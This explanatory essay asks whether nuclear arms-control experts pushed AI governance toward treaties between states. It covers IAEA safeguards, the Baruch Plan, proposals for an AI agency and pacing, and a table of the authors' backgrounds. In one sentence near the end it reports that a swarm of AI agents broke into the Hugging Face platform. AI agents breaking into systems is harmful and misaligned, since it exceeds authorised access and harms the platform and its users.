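# Did nuclear-trained experts push AI governance toward treaties between states?

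## What is the charge against nuclear-trained experts, and what is the defence?

AI governance is the effort to decide who may build and use powerful artificial intelligence, under which rules, and how outsiders could check that builders follow them. Nuclear governance is the set of treaties, inspections and military doctrines that governments have used since 1945 to try to keep atomic weapons few and unused. Writers on AI have borrowed a good deal from it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history, institutions or strategy for lessons about AI, and concluded that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophe and international security.

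Critics say that experts trained in nuclear arms control brought its habits into AI policy by focusing on agreements between governments, assets that inspectors can count, and deterrence. In their view, this drew attention away from the private companies that build AI, the spread of the technology, and domestic law. Defenders reply that the same training gave AI governance its most concrete proposals, namely ways to track computing power and promises that a rival can check. Both positions are hard to understand without knowing what nuclear specialists do, which includes at least three different kinds of work.

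### How nuclear governance works

Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, makes on civil nuclear programmes. The IAEA says they are meant to detect any misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Their legal basis is mostly the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the treaty's bargain in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons renounce them permanently and let inspectors verify that their programmes stay peaceful. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 agree to work toward disarmament.

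Inspectors start by checking a government's own reports of its nuclear material, and the IAEA also uses tamper-proof seals and cameras at the facilities. But a government can leave things out of its reports. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that the standard agreements should test whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. A further legal document, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors stronger powers in countries that accept it.

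In arms control, by contrast, the parties have the weapons and mean to keep some of them. Two rivals agree on a limit, such as the number of missiles or the size of a test explosion, and each then has to judge whether the other is keeping to it. Verification can be very intrusive. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. *If you can't trust, then verify* uses this example to argue for comparable checks on computers. Verification can also be done entirely from a distance, as it is by the network that monitors for nuclear tests.

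Deterrence requires neither inspectors nor an agreement. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the standard account of mutual assured destruction. If each side has weapons that would survive the other's first strike, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation discourages both from launching one. Deterrence depends on what each government believes about the other's forces. Panda adds that alliances, nonproliferation and negotiated limits have helped deterrence contain the dangers of nuclear weapons. Some AI strategists have adapted the doctrine, most prominently in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance.

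Safeguards and arms control both involve inspectors, but they verify different things. In their September 2026 essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear weapons field, object to treating the two as one, as outsiders often do. They call safeguards *intra*-state verification, in which an international agency looks inside a country to establish that a civil programme is civil. They call arms control verification *inter*-state, since the parties to an agreement use it to decide whether each other's observed behaviour matches the restrictions they accepted. AI thinkers who borrow from the nuclear case, they write, often "appear to flow freely between both". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sums up the difference as "trust but verify" for the superpowers and "never trust, just verify" for the inspectors of civil material.

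*We Need AI Treaties*, an advocacy piece from the Center for Humane Technology, combines two different kinds of nuclear verification. It describes nuclear nonproliferation as requiring adversaries to verify the number of warheads and to know whether a nuclear device was meant for a weapon or a power plant, then applies both requirements to the United States and China. Counting warheads is a task for two rivals with arsenals, while the IAEA is responsible for telling weapons programmes from power programmes, mostly in countries that have no arsenal.

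The IAEA negotiates its comprehensive safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Anyone who proposes that an agency modelled on the IAEA should inspect American and Chinese data centres is therefore asking both governments to accept a kind of scrutiny designed for other countries. There may be good reasons to ask for it, but the IAEA's record with states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons is weak evidence that two armed rivals would accept it. Arms control is the more relevant precedent, and there the parties had to negotiate each protocol afresh. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology also limited what inspectors could do.

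### What AI governance has to deal with

An obvious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that companies build AI. Firms around the world produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). The American government, by contrast, led nuclear weapons research and oversaw the safety arrangements itself. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists convened a roundtable of nuclear and AI specialists, who repeatedly raised this contrast and concluded that the US government cannot manage AI through secrecy or direct state control.

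AI does have a physical side. Training and running a large model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The supply chain for these chips is narrow. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, while Nvidia dominates chip design. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China.

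A finished model, by contrast, is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, unlike stealing a warhead. Some developers publish the trained parameters, which makes the model "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run it. Klyman and Piliero note that little can stop a model from spreading after that, and that users can cheaply remove its guardrails with some further training.

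Governments already act on all this at home and, to a much lesser extent, with each other. In June 2026, US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, without any treaty. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) opens with this episode and argues for intermediate options. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

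### Four claims inside one charge

The charge against nuclear-trained experts bundles together claims about who, what and with what effect. They are:

1. Influence: nuclear-trained people shaped the main proposals or rules for AI.
2. Preference: those people favoured state-centric models, meaning designs whose parties, duties and checks run mainly between governments.
3. Fit: such models suit AI badly.
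4. Neglect: other work suffered because of the attention these models received.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. For instance, Klyman and Piliero argue that copying how nuclear technology is governed will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. This is a version of the fit claim, but they offer no view on whose training led to the idea of copying it.

To establish influence, a critic needs to show who wrote the texts that others took up, or whose advice officials followed, and what careers those people had. A nuclear example in a policy paper is not enough, since anybody can use one. Hatz's review cannot settle this either. She selected its 43 works because they draw on the nuclear domain and recommend something for AI, so they show how people use the analogy but not how much AI governance as a whole depends on it. She also left out pieces that discuss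 the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so critics of the analogy are probably underrepresented.

Showing that nuclear training leads experts to prefer treaties requires comparing them with people who lack that training. If every nuclear-trained author recommended an international agency, but the heads of AI companies did so just as readily, nuclear training would explain very little. Nuclear precedents may also lead to proposals other than treaties. One of the four groups of studies in Hatz's review concerns domestic safety regulation. These studies draw on the licensing of nuclear power plants, nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses, very little of which involves relations between governments.

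Most of the criticism concerns how well the nuclear analogy fits AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in generality, access and strategic value. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can keep from others. Horowitz and Kahn argue that no input to AI is as easy to withhold, because chips leak, competitors catch up and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The value of AI also rises by degrees with performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. Klyman and Piliero agree with much of this but think the analogy holds better on access, since a large model, like a bomb, depends on finite physical inputs that few actors now hold in quantity. Panda doubts the parallel because physics lets the IAEA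 say roughly in advance how much uranium or plutonium is significant, while nobody has an equally firm figure for how much compute makes an AI system dangerous.

The objections apply to some parts of nuclear governance more than others, so a single verdict on "the nuclear analogy" is of little use to anyone designing an agreement. AI has no fixed danger threshold, which is a serious problem for a safeguards system built around significant quantities. This matters less for two governments that want to check a limit they have chosen, because negotiators can settle on a somewhat arbitrary number. The fact that AI models can be copied complicates both approaches.

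The charge of neglect is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what people would otherwise have done. Horowitz and Kahn assert that time and energy spent on an "IAEA for AI" are lost to more practical solutions, by which they mean technical standards and upgrading existing regulators. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports the same worry among experts who regard arms control parallels as a distraction from new frameworks. Neither text measures the loss. It is quite possible that the people who write about treaties would never have written about product standards, and that domestic rules came slowly for other reasons, such as lobbying, which McNamara also discusses at length.

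### Whom the critics actually blame

Very little of the published criticism is about people with nuclear careers. Horowitz and Kahn name Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates as people who draw the nuclear comparison. Klyman and Piliero name Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the analogy itself and takes her examples from a congressional commission, the US energy secretary and talk of AI developers as new Oppenheimers. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), criticises a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by hundreds of leading figures in AI research and development, and warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

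Some of the sharpest complaints come from nuclear specialists and are directed at people in AI. Panda and McKeon tell the AI verification community, affectionately, that they do not always love its nuclear analogies. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why AI's leading figures so often choose the nuclear weapon as their favourite comparison. The charge against nuclear-trained experts goes well beyond what these critics wrote. Supporting it would take evidence of what those experts preferred and how much influence they had, which arguments about whether the analogy fits do not provide.

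### Who counts as nuclear-trained

A nuclear-trained expert here is someone whose earlier career or main scholarship was in nuclear arms control, safeguards, nonproliferation or nuclear strategy. This definition excludes AI researchers who only borrow nuclear ideas.

Much of the dispute depends on who counts as a nuclear-trained expert. If everyone who invokes the IAEA counts, the influence claim is true by definition and the charge covers Altman. If only former treaty negotiators count, the group is so small that the claim could fail even though nuclear ideas are widespread in the field. The definition above falls between the two, and it distinguishes the spread of nuclear ideas from the influence of nuclear-trained experts.

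It still leaves some untidy cases. Christopher LaRoche and Panda clearly fall inside it, as fellows of a nuclear policy programme. So does Chris McGuire, who later moved to work on chips. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* introduces him as the State Department's former lead expert on US–Russian nuclear weapons and arms control policy. The critics need careers like his to make their case. His move supports the claim that nuclear experts influenced AI governance, but it does little to support the claim that they think in treaties, because export controls on chips are rules that a government imposes on companies under its own law.

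It is harder to tell whether Mauricio Baker counts as nuclear-trained. His *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how verification worked across three types of nuclear agreement in order to judge whether states could verify limits on AI. One such report shows that he drew carefully on nuclear experience, but not that he had a nuclear career. Large collaborations are harder still to classify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors, and the leading names come from Oxford's AI governance programme, Stanford and Harvard's Belfer Center, among others. An affiliation with a centre like Belfer does not reveal whether a person trained on nuclear weapons or on algorithms, so anyone sorting these authors would have to look up each career.

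Organised efforts to bring nuclear professionals into AI governance are recent. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) was written for an April 2026 event at which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days on lessons for AI. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first cohort of a programme that introduces nuclear policy professionals to AI companies. The event and the programme both came years after Altman and others had proposed an agency like the IAEA. If nuclear-trained people set the direction of the field, they did it earlier and by other routes, such as government posts like McGuire's.

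### The defence

People working on AI governance would be foolish to ignore nuclear specialists if they want commitments that rivals can verify. If the United States and China both wanted to limit some kind of AI development, each would have to find out whether the other was complying, and neither would take the other's word for it or hand over its secrets. Nuclear arms control specialists have decades of experience with this problem, including failures. They know how much depends on dull details such as the definition of a treaty-limited item, and that inspectors can sometimes work beside a rival's most sensitive factory without seeing inside.

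Defenders can also point to the successes of nuclear verification. Hatz summarises Baker as arguing that the verification problem for AI might shrink to a size nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, provided negotiators concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods in advance. Compute accounting is based on this reasoning. It involves keeping and checking records of how many AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners use them for. Newer techniques may also improve on nuclear verification. As Lawfare explains, cryptographic methods can let one party run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to the other without showing the data, whereas older methods often had inspectors looking at the weapons themselves.

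An interest in verification does not imply indifference to companies either. Panda and McKeon ask how anyone would know whether "domestic firms and international competitors alike" were honouring an agreement. A reliable record of who is using which chips would help a national regulator as well as a foreign inspector. Companies seem to want such tools too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which argues for verification and so is not a neutral source, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. If that demand came from inside the AI industry, nuclear experts are unlikely to have imposed it.

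Hatz adds that an analogy can be useful even where two things differ, which weakens many of the arguments about fit. Nuclear history offers a vocabulary for strategic competition, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments have discussed such proposals seriously before. It also supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed, on one reading because Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. A negotiator who knows this will be slower to offer Beijing an AI treaty with the same flaw. Hatz's argument does not depend on her job, though she works at a centre for nuclear disarmament and might be expected to think well of the subject.

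Nuclear specialists have also often been the ones urging caution. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that anyone could build a full AI counterpart to the nonproliferation regime, and LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. On this account, nuclear training protects against the naive use of nuclear history, and the critics are blaming the wrong people.

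The defence has the same problem as the charge. It attributes compute accounting and verifiable commitments to nuclear training, but at least some of the people who developed these ideas for AI look like AI researchers who had read nuclear history. If most of them were, nuclear-trained experts deserve less credit and less blame.

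## Who proposed treaties and a nuclear-style agency for AI?

Eight texts and public statements from 2021 to 2026 were the main steps in making an AI treaty, or an AI agency like the IAEA, a serious proposal. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, both of whom had long careers in nuclear policy, wrote one of them. A historian of early atomic diplomacy co-wrote another. The other six came from heads of AI companies, AI policy researchers and the UN secretary-general. On authorship alone, the claim that nuclear-trained experts pushed the field toward treaties looks weak, though critics who make it can cite Kissinger and Allison as one strong example.

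### The lesson of the Baruch Plan

The earliest of the eight, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), examines how governments responded to a dangerous new technology from 1944 to 1951. Zaidi and Dafoe published it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

Efforts to bring nuclear weapons under international control began before the first bomb was finished. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, took his fears about the weapon and a post-war arms race to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. In January 1946 the US secretary of state authorised a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared a plan for it. An international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on the most dangerous atomic work. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes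 that enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperative security measures rather than immediate punishment, so the plan needed Soviet cooperation to work. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, added penalties that no country could veto and presented his version in June 1946. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan of its own, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

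Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it once had. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a plan that did not lock in American dominance might well have failed too.

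Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the hopeful lesson that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy, as international control briefly did in Washington. They think two conditions favour such moments: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of rupture in international politics. The courses organisation BlueDot reprints this part of the study, including the two conditions, in its *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that support for radical schemes can be tenuous or cynical, that secrecy can do harm, and that technical experts can shape policy while opponents dismiss them as politically naive. Even trying to cooperate, they add, risks strategic and political loss.

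Zaidi and Dafoe asked nothing specific of governments in their study. They wanted to widen the range of options people would consider, and they listed the weaknesses of the nuclear comparison two years before the public argument about an "IAEA for AI" began. Besides the role of private companies and the lower barriers to entry, they noted that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments without anyone's permission, which is harder with AI. They added that a nuclear arsenal stops gaining much strategic value once it can survive a first strike, whereas the value of AI has no obvious plateau. They also warned that the whole period amounts to roughly one case, and that the Soviet side is thinly documented.

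Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who moved into AI governance. Waqar Zaidi qualifies as a nuclear-trained expert on a generous reading of the definition. He is a historian of schemes for international control, and he had written about plans to put aviation under international authority as well as about atomic energy. The people Dafoe and Zaidi thank include Alexandre Debs, a political scientist who has co-written a book on nuclear proliferation, but most of the others are known for work on AI or existential risk. A critic could fairly say that nuclear scholarship was present at the start, but it was there because people studying AI had looked for it.

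### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal is for an agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea lawyers discussed before AI companies did. Hatz lists a 2019 article by Reinmar Nindler in an international law journal and a 2021 article by Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, among the works that treat the IAEA as a model. The wider debate started in the spring of 2023. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson date it to a *Wired* article of 6 April by Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI ethics.

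Six weeks later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than humans. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security levels. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting some of the requirements such an agency might set, and that individual countries then implement them.

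The three had a second idea, which people quote less often. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing ones, or the leading developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast the capability of the best models grew each year. Amodei's proposal to pace AI development, three years later, has much in common with this idea.

The plan only loosely resembles the IAEA. The IAEA deals with governments, whereas OpenAI described an authority over "any effort" above the threshold, which in practice meant companies like itself. The three authors did not explain how governments would agree to foreign inspectors on those terms. They also excluded current products, arguing that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies and that projects below the threshold should not be subject to licences or audits. An AI company has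 an obvious commercial reason to prefer a distant agency for future systems to a regulator for present ones. That motive would explain the proposal at least as well as habits of thought from the nuclear field, although nothing in the post proves it.

The post has a slight connection to the Oxford study through Jade Leung. She is one of six people, mostly OpenAI staff, whom Altman and his co-authors thank, and Zaidi and Dafoe also thank her in their acknowledgments. She worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI before she joined OpenAI. This doesn't show who suggested the IAEA, which is a fairly obvious comparison anyway, but it suggests how nuclear history could have reached an AI company through AI governance researchers, without any nuclear specialist in between.

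Altman then promoted the comparison on a world tour in June 2023. Shortly afterwards, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI watchdog that would act like the IAEA, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore. Guterres is a career politician who was prime minister of Portugal and later ran the UN's refugee agency. His support gave the idea diplomatic standing, but a secretary-general cannot create such a body. Member states would have to agree on its powers and submit to them.

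Backovsky and Bryson wrote at the time that AI figures such as Chowdhury, Gary Marcus and Altman were pushing for an IAEA-like organisation, while experts from the nuclear field were advising against copying nuclear governance closely. Describing the whole second group as nuclear experts is a little generous. Ian Stewart and Matt Korda have clear nuclear credentials, but Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Divyansh Kaushik are better known for work on technology policy. Even without those three, the split is close to the reverse of what one would expect if nuclear-trained experts had pushed AI governance toward treaties.

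David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson favored a nuclear-style agency for AI. Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology whom Germany had nominated as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with 29 members at the time. She and Backovsky complain that the partnership cut its experts off from the governments they were supposed to advise and treated governance as off limits. They admire the IAEA for having a secretariat with technical skill and enough independence to contradict a powerful member. They cite 2003, when its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the American position by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bryson's preference for an agency seems to come more from a bad experience with a weak AI body than from any nuclear background.

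### Kissinger and Allison

In October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* published "The Path to AI Arms Control" by Kissinger and Allison. Of all the authors in this history, they best fit the claim that nuclear-trained experts pushed AI governance toward treaties. Kissinger made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons and foreign policy, and as Richard Nixon's national security adviser he helped negotiate the first American–Soviet limits on strategic arms. Allison wrote a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis, worked in the Pentagon on the former Soviet arsenal, and later wrote about nuclear terrorism. Their article addressed the American foreign policy establishment, and its title took the term "arms control" from their old field.

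Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise three recommendations in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and these are broader than the title suggests. Congress should establish a commission of AI, military and policy experts. Developers should face mandatory safeguards, such as extensive stress tests of new models before release. Washington should open serious discussions with China, which they regarded as the only other AI superpower. Only the last recommendation is a matter between governments, and it calls only for talks. Mandatory stress tests would be domestic regulation of private developers, the subject that nuclear-trained experts supposedly neglected.

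Kissinger and Allison also saw the main objections to their own analogy. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two men acknowledged the role of private companies and the digital nature of AI. They also pointed out that AI changes quickly and negotiations are slow, so the technology may have moved on before diplomats finish. This last point is a reason to doubt traditional treaties.

The charge still has some support. Treating AI as a contest between two superpowers takes little account of the spread of models to other countries and to individuals. Kissinger's influence also went beyond one essay. In 2021 he published a book on AI with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that introduced MAIM. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists his co-authors as its founder, Dan Hendrycks,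 and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. None of the three had a nuclear career, but Schmidt had spent years in conversation with Kissinger, then the most famous living nuclear strategist. That connection is probably the best starting point for critics who want to show influence that bylines conceal.

Kissinger and Allison published five months after OpenAI's post and four months after Guterres spoke, so they cannot have started the call for international control. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and incident channel that resembles Kissinger and Allison's third recommendation. But many other people, including AI executives, had asked for the same thing by then, so the resemblance does not show whose advice officials followed.

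### From chips to pacing

Cullen O'Keefe, an AI policy lawyer who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published "Chips for Peace" in 2024. He took the name and structure from Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to spread civil nuclear technology under international supervision. As Hatz describes the plan, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI development at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed outside. The third commitment comes from nonproliferation, and it is open to a complaint that critics have long made about the nuclear regime. A club of advanced countries that decides who may buy chips can entrench a global hierarchy. O'Keefe made domestic regulation part of the international agreement, so the two do not compete for attention in his plan.

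Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, trained in computer science and neuroscience. In 2025 he suggested combining an international research collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects and something like a technical UN to decide how countries use the results. States would have to pool their most advanced research as well as accept monitoring.

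The most demanding of the eight texts is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and banned kinds of research considered too dangerous. People could still use current AI applications that are safe. The restrictions would last until developers could proceed without the catastrophic risks that worry the authors. Much of the agreement concerns verification because the parties would not trust each other.

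This is about as state-centric as a proposal can be, and it came from a technical governance team at an AI safety institute. One of its members, Peter Barnett, had earlier co-written a set of case studies of international security agreements, which Hatz cites. He and his colleagues had evidently studied arms control, as AI researchers who want a treaty would. Campaigners have also studied arms control. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI campaign group ControlAI, cites the SALT agreements, the American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons from the 1970s, as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. It cites the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity.

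By 2026, pressure for coordination was coming from inside the largest AI companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI research. They believed their employers were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks, and they wanted any pacing to be coordinated internationally. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, similarly said that a real slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had done so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* classes this statement as a proposal for arms control.

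Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned this into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He proposed three steps:

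- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
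- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with proper attention to how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei's precedent for the evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Only the last step, global coordination, resembles arms control, and he is cautious about it. In November, he restated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He would therefore ask Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington kept withholding the chips Beijing wants. The Soviet Union objected to something similar in 1946, when the United States, then ahead in nuclear weapons, proposed the terms. Amodei may think the lead is worth more than the agreement, and he says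 that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Most of the November essay is about domestic legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. Dave Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September plan. Karpf objects that a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not set the race's pace. He worries about the industry policing itself rather than about diplomats ignoring it.

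### The authors and their training

The table sets out who made each proposal and which precedent they used.

| Proposal | Authors | Professional background | Model borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the Baruch Plan, 2021 | Zaidi and Dafoe | Historian of international control of aviation and atomic energy; political scientist in AI governance | Early plans for control of atomic energy, as a source of lessons |
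| Agency for superintelligence, May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI | Technology investor, software engineer, machine-learning researcher | IAEA |
| Support for an AI watchdog, June 2023 | Guterres | Politician and UN official | IAEA |
| "The Path to AI Arms Control", October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | Nuclear strategy, diplomacy and defence policy | American–Soviet arms control |
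| "Chips for Peace", 2024 | O'Keefe | Lawyer in AI policy | Atoms for Peace and nonproliferation |
| Remarks on global institutions, 2025 | Hassabis | Computer scientist and neuroscientist, company head | CERN, IAEA and the UN |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Technical governance team at an AI safety institute | Verified limits, as in arms control |
| Pacing essays, September and November 2026 | Amodei | Biologist, then AI researcher and company head | Banking supervision, with US–China coordination |

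Nuclear-trained experts clearly made one of the proposals in the table, or two if Zaidi counts as such an expert. The strongest demands on states, a halt to dangerous research and an authority with inspection powers, came from people not known for nuclear careers. This is evidence against the idea that people propose treaties because of nuclear training. Company heads and AI safety researchers proposed them without it, probably because they believed that no country or company could safely slow down alone.

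The table is a limited test because it covers only prominent public proposals, and much influence on policy happens in memos and meetings that aren't publicly credited to anyone. A nuclear specialist who advised OpenAI or the White House in private would not appear in it, though the burden is on the critics to identify such a person. It also gives little information about the earlier careers of the less famous authors, since someone on a technical governance team in 2025 may have done something quite different before.

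### The wider literature

Eight proposals are a small sample, and Hatz's review of scholarship on the nuclear analogy covered far more work. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". For the web search, she added phrases like "lessons from" and "historical precedent". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions. To be included, a work had to draw on the nuclear domain and be mainly about AI risk or governance. She also checked reference lists for more works.

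She excluded works that only argued for extending existing law to AI weapons or military decision aids. She counted the Cold War in general as part of the nuclear domain, so a study of prestige in the space race appears alongside studies of inspection. This left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address.

Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilárd's attempt to keep fission research secret before anyone had a bomb, and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals would be close behind even if the developers had wartime levels of security.

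A second group is about security and strategy, and includes MAIM. Writers in this group mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. One study combined a model of the nuclear security dilemma with a model of patent races and found that investment in safety can increase danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied American help with nuclear safety for Russia and China and found that sharing information about complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing secrets.

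The works on international institutions and agreements come closest to the charge. Hatz cites ten that discuss the IAEA as a model, but says most analyses of the idea also stress its limits, such as the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Many authors prefer to combine functions from several bodies, including those for aviation and climate science. Others, including Baker and the compute governance researchers around Girish Sastry, turn to hardware, and some favor arrangements with less intrusive checks. One team proposed an adapted NPT, in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share its benefits.

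The last group, on domestic safety regulation, is relatively new, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. Its authors borrow from nuclear power regulation the principle that a developer must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold. Several want a single external body to oversee audits or respond to incidents. Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the new national AI safety institutes created demand for this kind of advice. If so, some scholars were responding to rules that governments were already making when they applied the nuclear analogy to domestic law.

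Hatz draws on all four groups to defend the nuclear analogy as a source of concepts, warnings and bold ideas. The warnings can come from differences between the two fields, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. One team's revival of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control is among the bold ideas. Her defence is a good answer to critics who only list differences. It is less helpful when someone proposes copying an institution, because then the similarities matter.

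Hatz also noticed that earlier authors tended to write about the 1940s, when scientists foresaw a danger and governments searched for a response. More recent authors compare AI to later stages of nuclear history, with the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. She thinks this shift reflects the speed of AI progress, and warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. Her examples of the later work include O'Keefe and the compute governance researchers, who come from AI policy. They don't fit very well with another possible explanation, that nuclear specialists joined the field and introduced the focus on treaties.

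Her data cannot settle the matter, because she classified arguments and did not record the authors' earlier careers. She also searched only in English, so the review probably misses most Chinese and Russian arms control specialists. A proper test would add those careers and a matching set of papers that draw on aviation or finance.

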